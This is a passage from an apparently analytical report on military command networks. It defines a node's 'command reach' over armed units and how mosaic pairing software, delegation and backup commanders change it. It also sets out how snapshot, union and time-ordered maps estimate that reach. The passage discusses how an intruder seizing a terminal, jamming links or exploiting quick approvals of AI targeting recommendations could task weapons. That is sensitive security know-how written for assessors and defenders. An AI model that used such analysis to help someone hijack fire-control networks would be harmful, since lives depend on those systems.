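By its fourth round in early 2026, the Ivy Sting series had grown to more than 50 use cases, including links between Army and Marine Corps systems, according to company text published by ASDNews (2026). In May the 4th Infantry Division held a full division exercise, Ivy Mass, with two brigades fighting, a third in support, and a red team attacking with jamming and cyber intrusions. Bailey and Walker (2026) quote a sergeant saying that every forward observer had a device linked to the division's main system and that a fire support officer sent missions to the guns (*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*).

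The exercise also included launchers from outside the division. A battalion of the Colorado Army National Guard, a part-time force that normally answers to the state's governor, connected its truck-mounted HIMARS rocket launchers directly to the division's network. Pugh (2026), in *Colorado National Guard integrates rocket launchers into active-duty targeting network*, calls the test the first of its kind in the US military. Operators had previously routed, checked and approved targeting information by hand. In the exercise, an AI system matched the targets, and the battalion's soldiers kept final authority to approve or cancel a mission.

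This added several launchers to the weapons the division's targeting system could ask to fire. Whether they fell within its command reach depends on the Guard soldiers, because reach includes only units that accept the order. If a mission waits for a soldier's approval, an intruder in the network has to trick the soldier into giving it, but if the mission proceeds unless a soldier cancels it, the intruder needs only for the soldier to be distracted. Pugh's description fits either arrangement, and the difference could decide whether a security assessor counts the launchers as within reach.

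The connection also took preparation. The battalion's older computers could not run the new mapping software, so soldiers used commercial tablets. They put a radio in the launcher's cab to serve as a router, and two crews qualified on the equipment. As at White Sands, the set of weapons probably grew before the firing started, early enough that an assessor could have seen the change.

Distance is also becoming less of a limit on reach. In another May exercise, Lightning Surge 3, the 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, artillery systems and airspace management from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines at the same time, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In July the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to Project Convergence Capstone 6 in California, which involved nearly 10,000 troops from five countries and more than 90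 technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. These totals show the scale of the experiments, but an assessor would also need to know how many of the weapons any one headquarters could task.

### Weapons that change hands

Authority over a weapon can change in flight, as it routinely does when the US Air Force operates Reaper drones overseas. A crew near the runway has traditionally handled take-off and landing, while a second crew, often in the United States, takes over the aircraft and its missiles by satellite for the mission. Both crews need compatible control stations and the right access, and their commanders plan the transfer, so the possible controllers are few and known before take-off. A cautious assessor would count the drone among the weapons that each of them could command.

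Ukraine's artillery is a looser example. Its gunners have used software called GIS Arta, which collects target locations from drones and observers and helps pass each target to a unit that can hit it. An observer may therefore work with one battery one hour and another the next. An assessor estimating the software's reach would need to know whether a battery commander can turn a target down and whether targets can cross from one brigade to another. Ukraine has good reason to keep this information secret during the war.

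### The campaign against Iran

Wartime use should be better evidence than exercises. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, a US destroyer was firing Tomahawk missiles by 28 February 2026. A deadly strike on an Iranian school then drew press attention to the Pentagon's push for AI in targeting. In September, witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

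Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in input can produce very different outputs from statistical AI systems. He added that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

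The number of targets helps to explain their concern. US Central Command, whose region includes Iran, had told GAO before the campaign that new data tools increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and officials there thought that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. The average interval between targets would then fall from

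24 × 60 / 55 ≈ 26 minutes

to

24 × 60 × 60 / 5,000 ≈ 17 seconds.

Human review is still possible at the second interval. Fifty officers sharing the work around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, but a much smaller staff would have to approve most targets almost immediately.

This evidence is about approval and is barely relevant to premise 2. A headquarters can approve a thousand strikes a day through the same chain of command that used to approve ten. To test the premise, an assessor would need daily logs of which headquarters tasked which ships and aircraft, to see whether the pattern changed. The Pentagon has not published such logs.

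### What holds tasking in place

Standing orders may well still fix most tasking. The Pentagon originally described its plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control as connecting every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that this idea is now largely viewed as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO also found that the services and regional commands were developing their own systems, and that officials at several commands could not explain how their work served the common goal.

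Security rules also slow tasking. A service may have the authority to classify its data but not to move it between classification levels. Allies face a similar obstacle. Australia and Japan might each have an agreement to share data with the United States, but they cannot join the same network unless they also have one with each other. If target data cannot cross a boundary, a digital order that depends on it probably cannot either, so these barriers restrict a node's reach even though nobody designed them to. An assessor should not count on them lasting, because GAO has recommended that the Pentagon address the obstacles to sharing.

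The Pentagon's requirements point towards recombination, and software that met them would move authority as well as data. A document it completed in October 2024 lists twelve functions for joint command systems, including generating courses of action and selecting the best ones, distributing control, managing authorities such as rules of engagement, and giving direction to allied forces.

The Army is also buying in that direction. In June 2026 it chose a common data layer for its two test divisions, and it hopes to have them working in step by December (Williams 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). In August it declared its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) ready to scale (Terrill 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). It tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's *Army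 Modernization* (2026) found that it had neither a detailed schedule for this nor an estimate of the full cost.

Someone assessing a US division in 2026 could therefore learn most of its tasking relationships from its standing orders and exercise plans. Premise 2 describes that division poorly, but it is a more plausible description of the force the Pentagon wants in the 2030s.

The software is changing much faster than the chain of command. Heininger (2025) reports in *‘It’s about lethal formations’* that AXS reached the 4th Infantry Division on a Sunday night, and that soldiers trained on it the next day and fired with it that afternoon. During one deployment, the XVIII Airborne Corps produced 62 software updates in ten months. At that rate, an assessor who took a month to examine the software would finish about six versions behind, and any of those updates might have changed which units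 it could propose for a task.

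## What a node can command, and how changing pairings alter it

A software update changes what a node can command only if it changes whose orders a unit will accept. An update that lets a second headquarters send fire missions to a howitzer crew gives that headquarters a weapon to command, but one that only lets the crew watch a drone's video gives nobody a new weapon to command. Premise 1 of the argument against a ceiling is that what a node can command depends on the tasking relationships in force. Testing this premise means separating those relationships from the other connections in a kill web, most of which give no power over a weapon.

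### Four relations between nodes

The drone, officer and launcher that attacked a tank in the opening example are connected in four ways.

- Two nodes have a *data link* if one can send messages that the other's computer can read. The drone has a data link to the officer's terminal, and the terminal has one to the launcher.
- A node has a *dependency* on another if it needs the other's data to do its job. The launcher crew cannot aim without the drone's coordinates.
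- A node has *authority to task* a unit if the unit will accept its orders. The officer has this authority over the launcher.
- A node has *influence* over a decision-maker if its reports or recommendations can change what the decision-maker orders. The drone has influence over the officer.

These relations often occur together, but one can exist without another. The launcher depends on a drone that cannot give it orders, and a headquarters keeps its authority over a ship after the enemy has jammed every link between them.

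McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, divides a kill chain into sensors, communicators, processors, a decider and effectors (the nodes that carry out the decision). He calls each one an exploitable vulnerability because the chain cannot work without it. An enemy who wants to break the chain can therefore target any of them, but one who wants to fire the weapons gains far more from the decider. A hijacked sensor can influence the decider, while a hijacked relay can block an order but cannot forge one if the launcher checks the sender's key.

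Influence can become almost as strong as authority. Devitt (2022), writing on responsibility for civilian deaths caused by teams of people and AI, warns of decision systems that "nudge or coerce" people into following an algorithm's assessment. Devitt holds people to blame for a decision only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to choose. The same conditions help to distinguish influence from authority. An officer who has four seconds to accept a recommendation, and no other information, has almost no say in the decision.

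### Operational control, tactical control and support

Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a training paper on joint task forces, takes its definitions of authority between commanders from JP 1, the US military's basic statement of joint doctrine. The Joint Staff has since replaced that edition of JP 1, so the current wording may differ.

| Relationship | What the holder may do | Is the unit in the holder's reach? |
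|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Organise the force, assign its tasks and set its objectives | Yes, unless someone else keeps the authority to fire |
| Tactical control | Direct the unit's movements for an assigned task | Usually, depending on the powers the parent command keeps |
| Support | Set priorities and targets for help from another commander, who keeps the unit | Only if the unit acts on requests without that commander's approval |
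| Coordinating authority | Require other commanders to consult, without being able to compel agreement | No |

Joint Staff J7 describes the difference between control and support as one between owning a force and having access to it. Access can be enough for an intruder to use a unit. In direct support, as the U.S. Army defines it, a unit stays under its parent's command but answers another force's requests directly, and that force also positions it. If an artillery battery in direct support fires whenever the infantry brigade asks, an intruder in the brigade's headquarters can make it fire, even though the brigade doesn't command it.

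Commanders do not always agree about what a command relationship allows. Joint Staff J7 often found that a headquarters given tactical control (TACON) of a unit believed it could direct the unit fully, while the parent command thought it had kept the power to assign missions and set priorities. One task force coined the label "TACON (+)" to make clear that it could both task and position the units it received. An assessor who relied on the relationship's label alone could misjudge which headquarters a unit would obey, so it would be safer to ask the unit's crew whose orders they would carry out.

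Permission to fire complicates this further, because a commander who can move a missile battery does not necessarily have *engagement authority*, the authority to order or approve an attack on a target. In air defence, the rules are in a plan that covers a whole theatre of war. Honest MOS, an unofficial glossary of military terms, describes this plan as an air defence battalion's legal authority to engage. The plan contains a weapons-control status and the criteria for telling friend from foe, and commanders update it constantly.

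Under "weapons hold", a crew fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not identified as friendly. A change from hold to free gives no commander more reach, because the crews no longer need an order, but it makes a false track on their screens more dangerous. Delegation can add to reach. Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to delegate mission approval to subordinates so that they can seize brief opportunities, and every subordinate who receives that power becomes a more useful target for an intruder.

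### Reach at a moment and over a period

For a node *n* and a time *t*, command reach is

R(n, t) = the set of armed units that would accept an order from *n* at time *t*.

Here, an order means an order to use weapons. An intruder could also do harm by sending launchers to the wrong place, but an assessor should count the units a node can move separately, because a commander may be able to move more units than he can order to fire.

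"Would accept" includes units that *n* has never tasked but that would act on its order if one came. The order must be able to reach the unit, so a unit that is out of contact drops out of the set until a link returns. The node *n* must also be able to give the order alone. A launcher that fires only when two officers approve is in neither officer's reach, although an intruder who captured both could fire it. An armed unit is in its own reach, since whoever takes over a launcher can fire it.

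Over a period *T*, command reach is

R(n, T) = the set of armed units that are in R(n, t) for at least one moment *t* in *T*.

The officer in premise 1 could task two launchers at nine o'clock and eight at ten. If the eight include the first two, his reach over the hour is eight launchers. If all eight are new, it is ten, although he could never have tasked more than eight at once. In that case, an intruder who expects to be caught after one burst of orders would wait until ten o'clock and task eight launchers, while one who could stay hidden for the hour could task all ten. Reach over a period is never smaller than reach at any moment within it, and the difference grows when pairings change often.

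An order can also take effect after the node that sent it has lost authority over the unit, because the units Clark and colleagues describe act on their own once tasked. Suppose an intruder at the officer's terminal tasks a drone at 9:55, the drone passes to another commander at 10:00, and it strikes at 10:20. The drone is outside the officer's reach when it strikes. Cutting off the terminal at 10:00 would have prevented new orders but would not have recalled the drone, especially if jamming kept its new commander from contacting it.

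An assessor can allow for this by starting the period earlier. If no order stays valid for longer than *d*, every unit that is acting on *n*'s orders at time *t* belongs to

R(n, [t − d, t]).

If orders have a 30-minute time limit, the set for 10:20 includes everything the officer could task from 9:50 onwards, including the drone. If orders have no time limit, the set has to include everything the officer could task since the start of the operation.

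### An example force of 40 armed units

Consider a force with four commanders, each with five sensors and ten armed units. It has 64 nodes in all: 4 commanders, 20 sensors and 40 armed units. Each armed unit accepts orders only from its own commander, and the commanders do not command one another. A sensor has a reach of zero and an armed unit has a reach of one, namely itself. A commander's reach is ten armed units, and

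10 / 40 = 25 percent.

Changes in the pairings affect that figure very differently. If the first commander's software replaces one of his drones with another of his own during a strike, his reach is still ten, because he could already task both. If he starts to receive tracks from a sensor that belongs to the second commander, the force gains a data link and a dependency, and the sensor's data can influence his decisions, but his reach is still ten.

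If the first commander borrows three of the second commander's armed units, he can task 13 of the 40, or 32.5 percent. The second commander's reach falls to seven if the borrowed units stop accepting his orders, but stays at ten if they accept orders from both.

Premise 1 is therefore true, but it covers less of a mosaic force's behaviour than it appears to. The software may change which units work together many times an hour without altering anyone's reach, as long as it chooses among units the commander could already task. Reach changes when a unit joins or leaves that set, for instance when commanders lend units or the force splits into cells. Both kinds of change occurred in the exercises described earlier. The Army's new software mostly sent existing fire missions by a faster route, while the airmen who told a howitzer to fire at White Sands had gained the ability to task another weapon.

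Reach also depends on contact, so it can change while every tasking relationship stays the same. If the enemy jams four of the first commander's units, his reach falls to six until the links return. To get a figure that jamming could not affect, an assessor would count all the units that would accept the commander's orders if those orders arrived.

### Sensors, bidders and stand-in commanders

A sensor that reports a false track can cause a missile launch without giving an order. In the example force, a hijacked sensor could report an enemy ship where a ferry is sailing, and its commander might order an attack. The sensor's reach is still zero, because the launcher would be accepting an order from the commander, who could have decided not to give it. An assessor should record this danger separately, as influence. An assessor can read the rules that determine whether a launcher accepts a valid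 order, but an officer's belief in a false track depends on how tired he is and what else he can see.

The answer is different if no person or program can choose whether to fire. If the launcher fires automatically at any track that meets set criteria, a hijacked sensor that can produce such a track can make it fire, so the launcher belongs in the sensor's reach. An assessor can therefore ask whether any node between the sensor and the weapon can refuse. An officer who normally approves every track within seconds can formally refuse, but Devitt's warning suggests treating the launcher as within reach anyway.

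Bidding makes a node's reach look smaller than it is. The navy captain who wanted to silence a radar was in contact with 14 armed units and marked nine of them as available. Only a few won the bidding. Her reach includes the losing bidders, because a different command would have produced different winners. It also includes the five units she held back to defend her ships, because an intruder at her terminal could mark them as available. Her reach is therefore 14. It would be nine only if somebody else chose which units were available and her terminal could not change that choice.

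The captain's reach over a unit from another service depends on how that unit makes its offer. If a squadron bids in DARPA's marketplace but its own commander approves each request, the captain could influence that commander but would have no authority over the aircraft. If the squadron makes a standing offer and its computers accept any matching request, the aircraft are within her reach.

A hijacked drone could exaggerate its abilities in its bids, win task after task and fail at them all. That would damage the operation, but the drone's reach would still be one, since winning a task gives it no power over other units. The program that runs the auction is also a node, and its reach may be much larger.

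When links fail, reach can pass to someone who had almost none. The patrol boat lieutenant's reach rose from one at 11:00 to five at 11:05, after the software put him in command of the northern units. Measured over those five minutes, his reach was five, but an assessor who had looked only at his rank and his boat would have recorded one.

The captain's reach fell from 14 to nine at the same time. When the links return, each officer's reach depends on the assignment rules. If the northern units go straight back to the captain, the lieutenant's reach returns to one. If they accept orders from both officers for a while, the captain has 14 again and the lieutenant keeps his five.

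McGiffin instead expects authority to move back up the chain of command. He argues that intermediate headquarters become superfluous as networks give senior commanders nearly immediate information and AI speeds up their analysis. Autonomous platforms may also replace some subordinate units, which would move control upward too. In the example force, a single senior commander with direct authority over all 40 armed units would have a reach of 100 percent.

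### Losing a node and having it captured

If the enemy destroys a node, the force loses whatever the node contributed, but an intruder who captures it also gains whatever it could command. A force can therefore be well prepared to lose a node and still be badly exposed if one is captured.

Research on resilience tends to measure loss, as the studies of the carrier group and the combat network did. *A Games-in-Games Approach to Mosaic Command and Control Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, to design a force that keeps working when any single drone or ground robot disappears. Each machine plays one game against an attacker such as a jammer, a longer one alongside the other machines, and a third in which it plans the stages of the mission. The method seeks an equilibrium in which no machine could do better by changing its own behaviour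 alone.

In the case study, a network of drones and a network of ground robots try to stay connected with each other. The score is *algebraic connectivity*, which is zero if a network has split into separate parts and generally larger the harder it is to split. For the four commanders in the example force, it would be about 0.6 if radio links joined them in a line, 2 if the links formed a ring, and 4 if every commander had a link to every other. The simulated network stayed connected with a jammer present at every step. It also recovered soon after a spoofing attack that began at step 35 and lasted six steps.

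Spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals, comes closer to capture than jamming does. But the score would not change if an intruder took over one of the commanders and kept his radio working normally, because the score measures data links, not the authority that command reach depends on.

Whether spare pairings help an intruder depends on which part of the kill chain they duplicate. The example force starts with

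4 × 5 × 10 = 200

possible kill chains. If every commander can use all 20 sensors, the number rises to 4 × 20 × 10 = 800. The force can then lose several sensors with little harm, and each commander's reach is still 25 percent. If every commander instead keeps his own five sensors but can task all 40 armed units, the number is 4 × 5 × 40, again 800. Now each commander's reach is 100 percent. Both designs give a commander four times as many ways to attack a target, but only the second gives an intruder more weapons.

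The second design does protect against the loss of a commander. If each armed unit accepts orders from *k* of the four commanders, the commanders' reaches add up to 40*k*, because each unit is counted *k* times, and the average reach is 10*k*. The force can lose any *k* − 1 commanders and every unit will still have at least one.

| Commanders each unit obeys | Commanders the force can lose with every unit still under command | Average reach of a commander |
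|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 units (25 percent) |
| 2 | 1 | 20 units (50 percent) |
| 3 | 2 | 30 units (75 percent) |
| 4 | 3 | 40 units (100 percent) |

The average is the best case for a defender, because at least one commander always has that much reach or more. With four commanders and standing authority of this kind, average reach rises by 25 percentage points for each additional commander whose loss the force can withstand.

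American doctrine tends to keep *k* low. Joint Staff J7 restates the rule that two commanders may not hold the same command relationship over the same force at once. One may still hold operational control while another holds tactical control, and support relationships can add more. The U.S. Army's *The challenging world of command and support relationships* mentions a unit having more than one customer as a reason to choose support over command, and several headquarters may be able to call on such a unit.

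A backup commander does not need authority all the time. Each armed unit could obey its own commander and accept orders from a named deputy only after that commander is out of action. Each commander would then control ten units until a loss occurred. But a unit has to know that its commander is gone. If it treats silence as proof, an intruder at the deputy's terminal can jam the commander's radio and gain control of ten more units. If it waits for a superior to confirm the change, jamming may block the confirmation when the force most needs the deputy.

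Adding commanders also reduces the average share of the force that each one can reach, which is *k*/*m* for *m* commanders. With eight commanders and two for each unit, the average reach is 25 percent, the same as with four commanders and no backup, but the force can lose any one commander and every unit will still have another. McGiffin's centralised force has one commander, so *k* and *m* are both one. An adversary who captures him gains all 40 armed units, and losing him leaves all 40 without orders.

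More commanders also mean more terminals to protect and more links between them. Chen and Zhu point out that connecting networks gives an attack more opportunity to spread between them. An intruder who moved from one of the eight terminals to a second could control up to 20 armed units, half the force, even though no single commander could task more than ten.

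## Estimates drawn from a fixed map

To estimate a node's reach before a force deploys, an assessor needs a map of who can task whom. The map might come from the organisation chart on a particular day or from the log of an exercise. Premise 3 of the argument against a ceiling is that an assessment can examine only relationships that already exist or are planned. The harm this does depends on the kind of map. Some maps omit links that will exist later, and some show chains of links that no order could ever travel along.

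### One commander over six periods

The example force has four commanders and 40 armed units, and each commander starts with ten. Suppose software now moves units between commanders during an operation. In each of periods two through six, the first commander gains two units he has not held before and gives up the two he has held longest. He never holds more than ten.

A *snapshot* shows the links that exist at one moment. Every snapshot shows ten units under the first commander, or 25 percent of the force.

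A *union map* shows every link that existed at any time during a period, without the times. Over the six periods the first commander has held

10 + 5 × 2 = 20

units, or 50 percent.

A *time-ordered map* shows the same links as a fixed map, along with when each one existed. Both give a total of 20 units for the whole operation, but the time-ordered map also shows that the intruder held only ten at once.

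An assessor could instead draw a *permitted map*, which shows every link the assignment rules allow, even if it is never used. If the rules let the software assign any unit to any commander, the first commander's share is all 40 units, or 100 percent.

By the sixth period the commander has given up all ten of his original units, so a snapshot from the first period still gives the right share of launchers, 25 percent, but identifies the wrong ones. Anyone who used it to decide which crews should double-check his orders would warn ten crews that no longer take orders from him.

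The union map's figure depends on how long the record runs. After *p* periods the commander has held 10 + 2(*p* − 1) units, which reaches 40 in the sixteenth period. If the exercise lasted six periods and the real operation lasts sixteen, a union map from the exercise gives half the true figure, even though the software behaved the same way both times.

### When the order of events matters

The union map of a period shows exactly which weapons a commander could order directly during that period. Timing matters only when an order passes through another node.

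Let A be a headquarters, B a program that passes on A's orders, and C a launcher. If A may task B at noon and B may task C at one o'clock, A's order can wait at B for an hour and then go to C. If the times are swapped, B has already lost its authority over C when A's order arrives, and the order goes no further. The union map contains the links A–B and B–C in both cases, so it shows a path from A to C even when no order could take it. The same reasoning applies to an intruder who moves from A to B instead of sending an order.

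Recording how often each link occurs does not solve the problem. *Causality-Driven Slow-Down and Speed-Up of Diffusion in Non-Markovian Temporal Networks* (2013) describes two small networks, each with four nodes and 27 time steps, in which every link occurs equally often. The networks differ only in the order of their contacts, but this changes which indirect paths exist.

The order in which links are active can determine whether one node reaches the whole force. Enright, Meeks and Skerman (2018), in *Assigning times to minimise reachability in temporal graphs*, consider a group of *r* nodes all linked to one another, each with *s* further nodes linked only to it. If the links inside the group come first, every member of the group can reach all *r*(*s* + 1) nodes, but if the outer links come first, no node can reach more than *r* + *s*.

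With *r* = 4 and *s* = 10, the two figures are 44 and 14, and the network is the example force without its sensors but with commanders who can also give orders to one another. Suppose they can give each other orders only in the morning and can task weapons only in the afternoon. An order from the first commander can then reach the other three in the morning and all 40 armed units in the afternoon. If they instead task weapons in the morning and one another in the afternoon, his orders reach only ten armed units. The union map is the same for both days and gives 100 percent.

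### Calculating reach in a network that changes

A computer can store a fixed map as a matrix *M*, a table with a row and a column for every node. An entry is 1 if the row's node can task the column's node directly, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying *M* by itself gives the pairs of nodes that a path of two links connects, and a further multiplication gives the paths of three links. If any total above 1 counts as 1, and ∨ means "or", then

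*P* = *M* ∨ *M*² ∨ *M*³ ∨ …

contains a 1 for every pair that a path of any length connects. The number of armed units marked in a node's row is its reach through chains of orders.

Lentz, Selhorst and Sokolov (2012), in *Unfolding accessibility provides a macroscopic approach to temporal networks*, extended this calculation to networks that change. They use one matrix for each time step, from *M*₁ to *M*ₜ. The union map is *M*₁ ∨ *M*₂ ∨ … ∨ *M*ₜ, and the time-ordered version of *P* is the product

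(1 ∨ *M*₁)(1 ∨ *M*₂) … (1 ∨ *M*ₜ).

The 1 in each bracket stands for the identity matrix, which links every node to itself, so that an order can wait where it is for a step. With two steps the product becomes

1 ∨ *M*₁ ∨ *M*₂ ∨ *M*₁*M*₂.

The last term covers paths that use a link from the first step and then one from the second. There is no *M*₂*M*₁ term, because an order cannot travel backwards in time. In the noon and one o'clock example, *M*₁*M*₂ has an entry for A and C when A's link to B comes first and is empty when the times are swapped.

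Lentz and colleagues then measure how far a union map can be trusted. Their *causal fidelity* is the share of its connected pairs that remain connected once the order of events counts:

*c* = (pairs connected in the time-ordered map) / (pairs connected in the union map).

A value of 1 means that ignoring the order caused no error. In the small example, the union map connects three pairs, not counting each node's path to itself: A to B, B to C and A to C. The value of *c* is 3/3 = 1 when the times are in the helpful order and 2/3, or about 0.67, when they are swapped.

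| Network | Nodes | Period | Causal fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face contacts at a conference | 113 | 3 days | 0.99 |
| Pig trade between German farms | 89,745 | about 15 months | 0.72 |
| Sexual contacts between prostitutes and customers | 16,730 | 6 years | 0.38 |

The spread probably depends on how often contacts recur. People at a conference meet repeatedly, so a path that fails at ten o'clock will probably work by eleven. In the sexual contact network, by contrast, the union map shows about 2.6 times as many connected pairs as existed. Farm traffic fits the same pattern. *Modelling and assessing additional transmission routes for porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome virus* compared the movements of pigs with those of the vehicles that serve pig farms. Fidelity was above 32 percent in every network and over 90 percent for feed trucks, which formed the densest network.

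None of these networks is a military force, but the pattern suggests that a union map of one should be nearly right about chains of orders within a cell whose members task one another all day. It would overstate those chains most where a commander borrows a launcher only once.

An average can hide the worst case, which matters more to an assessor. Lentz, Koher and colleagues (2016), in *Disease Spread through Animal Movements*, repeated the pig trade analysis with four years of data on 97,980 farms and other premises. The fidelity was 0.74, so the union map overstated the average outbreak by about 35 percent. It overstated the largest possible outbreak by only 15 percent, at 41,369 premises instead of 35,905. But the union map distinguished poorly between premises. It showed that 58 percent of them could each infect about 40,000 others and that the rest could infect at most 70. In the time-ordered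 map, premises were spread across the whole range between those two figures. A military assessor who ranked nodes by a union map might likewise protect two headquarters equally when one had a far longer reach.

Snapshots did much worse. The data contain about 6.36 million trades over 1,461 days, or about 4,350 a day, and the union map has 315,333 links, so one day's snapshot shows about 1.4 percent of them. The paper's rough figure of 10 percent does not fit its own totals. Even the few chains in a snapshot may be unusable, because a disease rarely passes through several farms in one day. Similarly, an order that takes ten minutes to pass from one headquarters to the next may not get through if the links last only five minutes.

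The matrix product lets an order wait at a node indefinitely, but military orders often expire. Kivelä, Cambe and colleagues (2017) allow for this in *Mapping temporal-network percolation to weighted, static event graphs* by setting a maximum wait. They represent each contact as a point and draw an arrow from it to every later contact that could pass the same thing on, labelling the arrow with the waiting time between the two. Deleting every arrow whose wait is too long leaves only the usable paths. With a 30-minute limit, A can no longer reach the launcher in the noon and one o'clock example.

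*Directed Percolation in Temporal Networks* (2021) uses the same representation to find the permitted wait at which reach in real networks suddenly becomes large. If a military network has such a threshold, cutting the lifetime of relayed orders from an hour to 40 minutes might change almost nothing, while cutting it to 30 might break most of the chains. An expiry time does not reduce direct reach, since a commander can send the order again.

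### Using an old map for a new operation

Even a perfect record describes an operation that has ended. *Predicting Epidemic Risk from Past Temporal Contact Data* (Valdano, Poletto and colleagues, 2015) examined how much records of past contacts reveal about the next outbreak. In the first network studied, the Italian cattle trade among 215,264 premises from 2006 to 2010, no two yearly maps shared more than half their links. In the second, sexual contacts reported on a Brazilian website, maps of different half-years shared less than 10 percent.

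Yet the overall shape of the cattle network hardly changed. The number of farms with one supplier, or with ten, stayed much the same from year to year while the suppliers changed. Similarly, the first commander in the example force has ten units in every period but none of the original ones at the end. Valdano and colleagues warn that a node with very many contacts in one map may be marginal or even isolated in the next, so a list of the most dangerous nodes can go out of date while the statistics behind it still look sound.

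They did find something in old records that helps. A node's *loyalty* between two periods is

(partners it had in both periods) / (partners it had in either).

The first commander holds twelve different units across two consecutive periods and keeps eight of them, so his loyalty is 8/12, or 0.67. Across the first and sixth periods he holds twenty and keeps none, so his loyalty is 0. In simulated outbreaks, loyalty was closely related to whether a node infected on the old map would be infected again on the new one. The researchers could use it to make accurate predictions for both networks, though the share of nodes they could predict varied.

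An assessor with good exercise logs could probably produce a respectable estimate in a similar way, but two differences from farming would weaken it. Farmers have habits and contracts, whereas pairing software chooses by position, remaining ammunition and radio contact, all of which the enemy is trying to change. An intruder at a commander's terminal can also ask for units, while a cattle disease cannot change who trades with whom. An honest commander's log shows the launchers he needed, but an intruder would request every launcher the rules allowed, many of which would not be in the log.

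### Searching for the best and worst schedules

When the links and their times are known, a computer can calculate reach quickly by searching outward from each node in turn. The work grows roughly as *n*(*n* + *m*) for *n* nodes and *m* links. The problem is harder when the schedule is still open. A designer may want to find the schedule that minimizes the largest reach, while an assessor may want the one that maximizes it.

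Most versions of both problems are *NP-hard*. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the cases get bigger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Enright and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard when the designer can choose the order of the links but cannot remove any. Trying every order is practical only for small cases. Ten groups of links have 3.6 million possible orders, and a computer checking a million a second would finish in four seconds. Twenty groups have 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and the same computer would need about 77,000 years.

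They also found easier cases, including one that resembles a traditional army. If links run in one direction and never form a loop, as in a strict chain of command, a fast method exists, provided the designer can reschedule each link separately. If groups of links have to switch on together, the problem is hard even without loops. Mosaic software that moves a whole cell of units to a new commander at once would switch links in groups.

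Removing links is no easier. *Deleting edges to restrict the size of an epidemic in temporal networks* (Enright, Meeks and colleagues, 2018) shows that deciding whether deleting a given number of links can keep every node's reach below a set limit is NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check). This holds even with two time steps and a limit of seven nodes, counting the starting node. *Optimizing Reachability Sets in Temporal Graphs by Delaying* (Deligkas and Potapov, 2020) studies postponing links instead. It shows that several goals are computationally hard to meet, even on very simple networks, and gives a fast method for shrinking reach when the designer may delay as many links as necessary.

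For the assessor, *A Note on the Complexity of Maximizing Temporal Reachability via Edge Temporalisation* (Balliu, Brunelli and colleagues, 2023) proves that it is NP-hard to choose times for one-way links so that as many pairs as possible become connected. *Maximizing Reachability via Shifting of Temporal Paths* (Deligkas, Döring and colleagues, 2026) examines how to shift train timetables so that one station can reach the most others, which is much like planning relay drones that carry messages along set routes. Every version it studies is NP-hard, although the work stays manageable when there are few routes and no limit on the shifts.

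The most useful result for an assessor concerns a schedule that is known but slightly wrong. In *Reachability in temporal graphs under perturbation*, Enright, Larios-Jones and colleagues (2024) ask how far any node could reach if up to ζ link times were each off by up to δ steps. This problem is also NP-complete, and the proof helps show why. Its construction resembles a headquarters linked to many relays, each linked to several launchers. Every link is active only at step 2, and an order takes a full step to cross a link, so it reaches the relays too late to go further. If one relay's link to the headquarters is active a step early, that relay can pass the order to all its launchers. To find how few early links would expose every launcher, the assessor has to find the smallest set of relays that covers them all, which is a well-known hard problem.

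If any number of links may be off schedule, however, the problem becomes easy. The assessor treats each link as available at every moment within δ steps of its scheduled times and calculates the earliest time an order could reach each node. These earliest routes form a tree that uses each link at only one time, so a single set of timing errors could produce all the arrivals together. The resulting figure may be too high if only a few links are off schedule, but it can't be too low, because allowing more errors never removes a possibility.

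The hardness results therefore matter mostly to someone who wants the exact worst case or the best possible schedule. Someone who only needs a safe upper bound can assume the worst about every link's timing, or ignore timing and use a union map, and then run one quick search from each node.

### Which maps can undercount

Every chain of orders that works during an operation consists of links that existed at some time in it, so the union map of that operation contains the chain. If the force obeyed its assignment rules, the rules permitted each of those links, so the permitted map contains the chain as well. For any node,

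time-ordered reach ≤ union reach ≤ permitted reach.

The perturbation study proves that adding links to a network never reduces a node's reach, so a map that contains every link the operation will use cannot underestimate that reach.

| Map | For the operation it records | For a later operation |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Can undercount, and can overcount chains whose links lapse before an order gets through | Can err either way |
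| Union map | Can only overcount, and only for chains of orders | Can err either way |
| Time-ordered map | Exact if the recorded times are right | Can err either way |
| Permitted map | Can only overcount | Can only overcount while the rules hold |

The time-ordered map is the most accurate record but also the most vulnerable to clock errors. If one places B's link to the launcher at 12:04 and A's link to B at 12:05, when A's link actually came first, a working chain disappears from the map. The union map is unaffected because it does not record times.

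The last row of the table holds only if the assessor has listed every node, including the pairing software and the small translation computers that are easily overlooked as commanders. The rules must also cover every way a unit can come to accept someone's orders, such as loans, new cells and deputies who take over. Units must refuse orders that the rules forbid, and the rules must not change after the assessment. If a launcher crew obeys a headquarters that the rules exclude, the map is missing a link and its figure may be too low.

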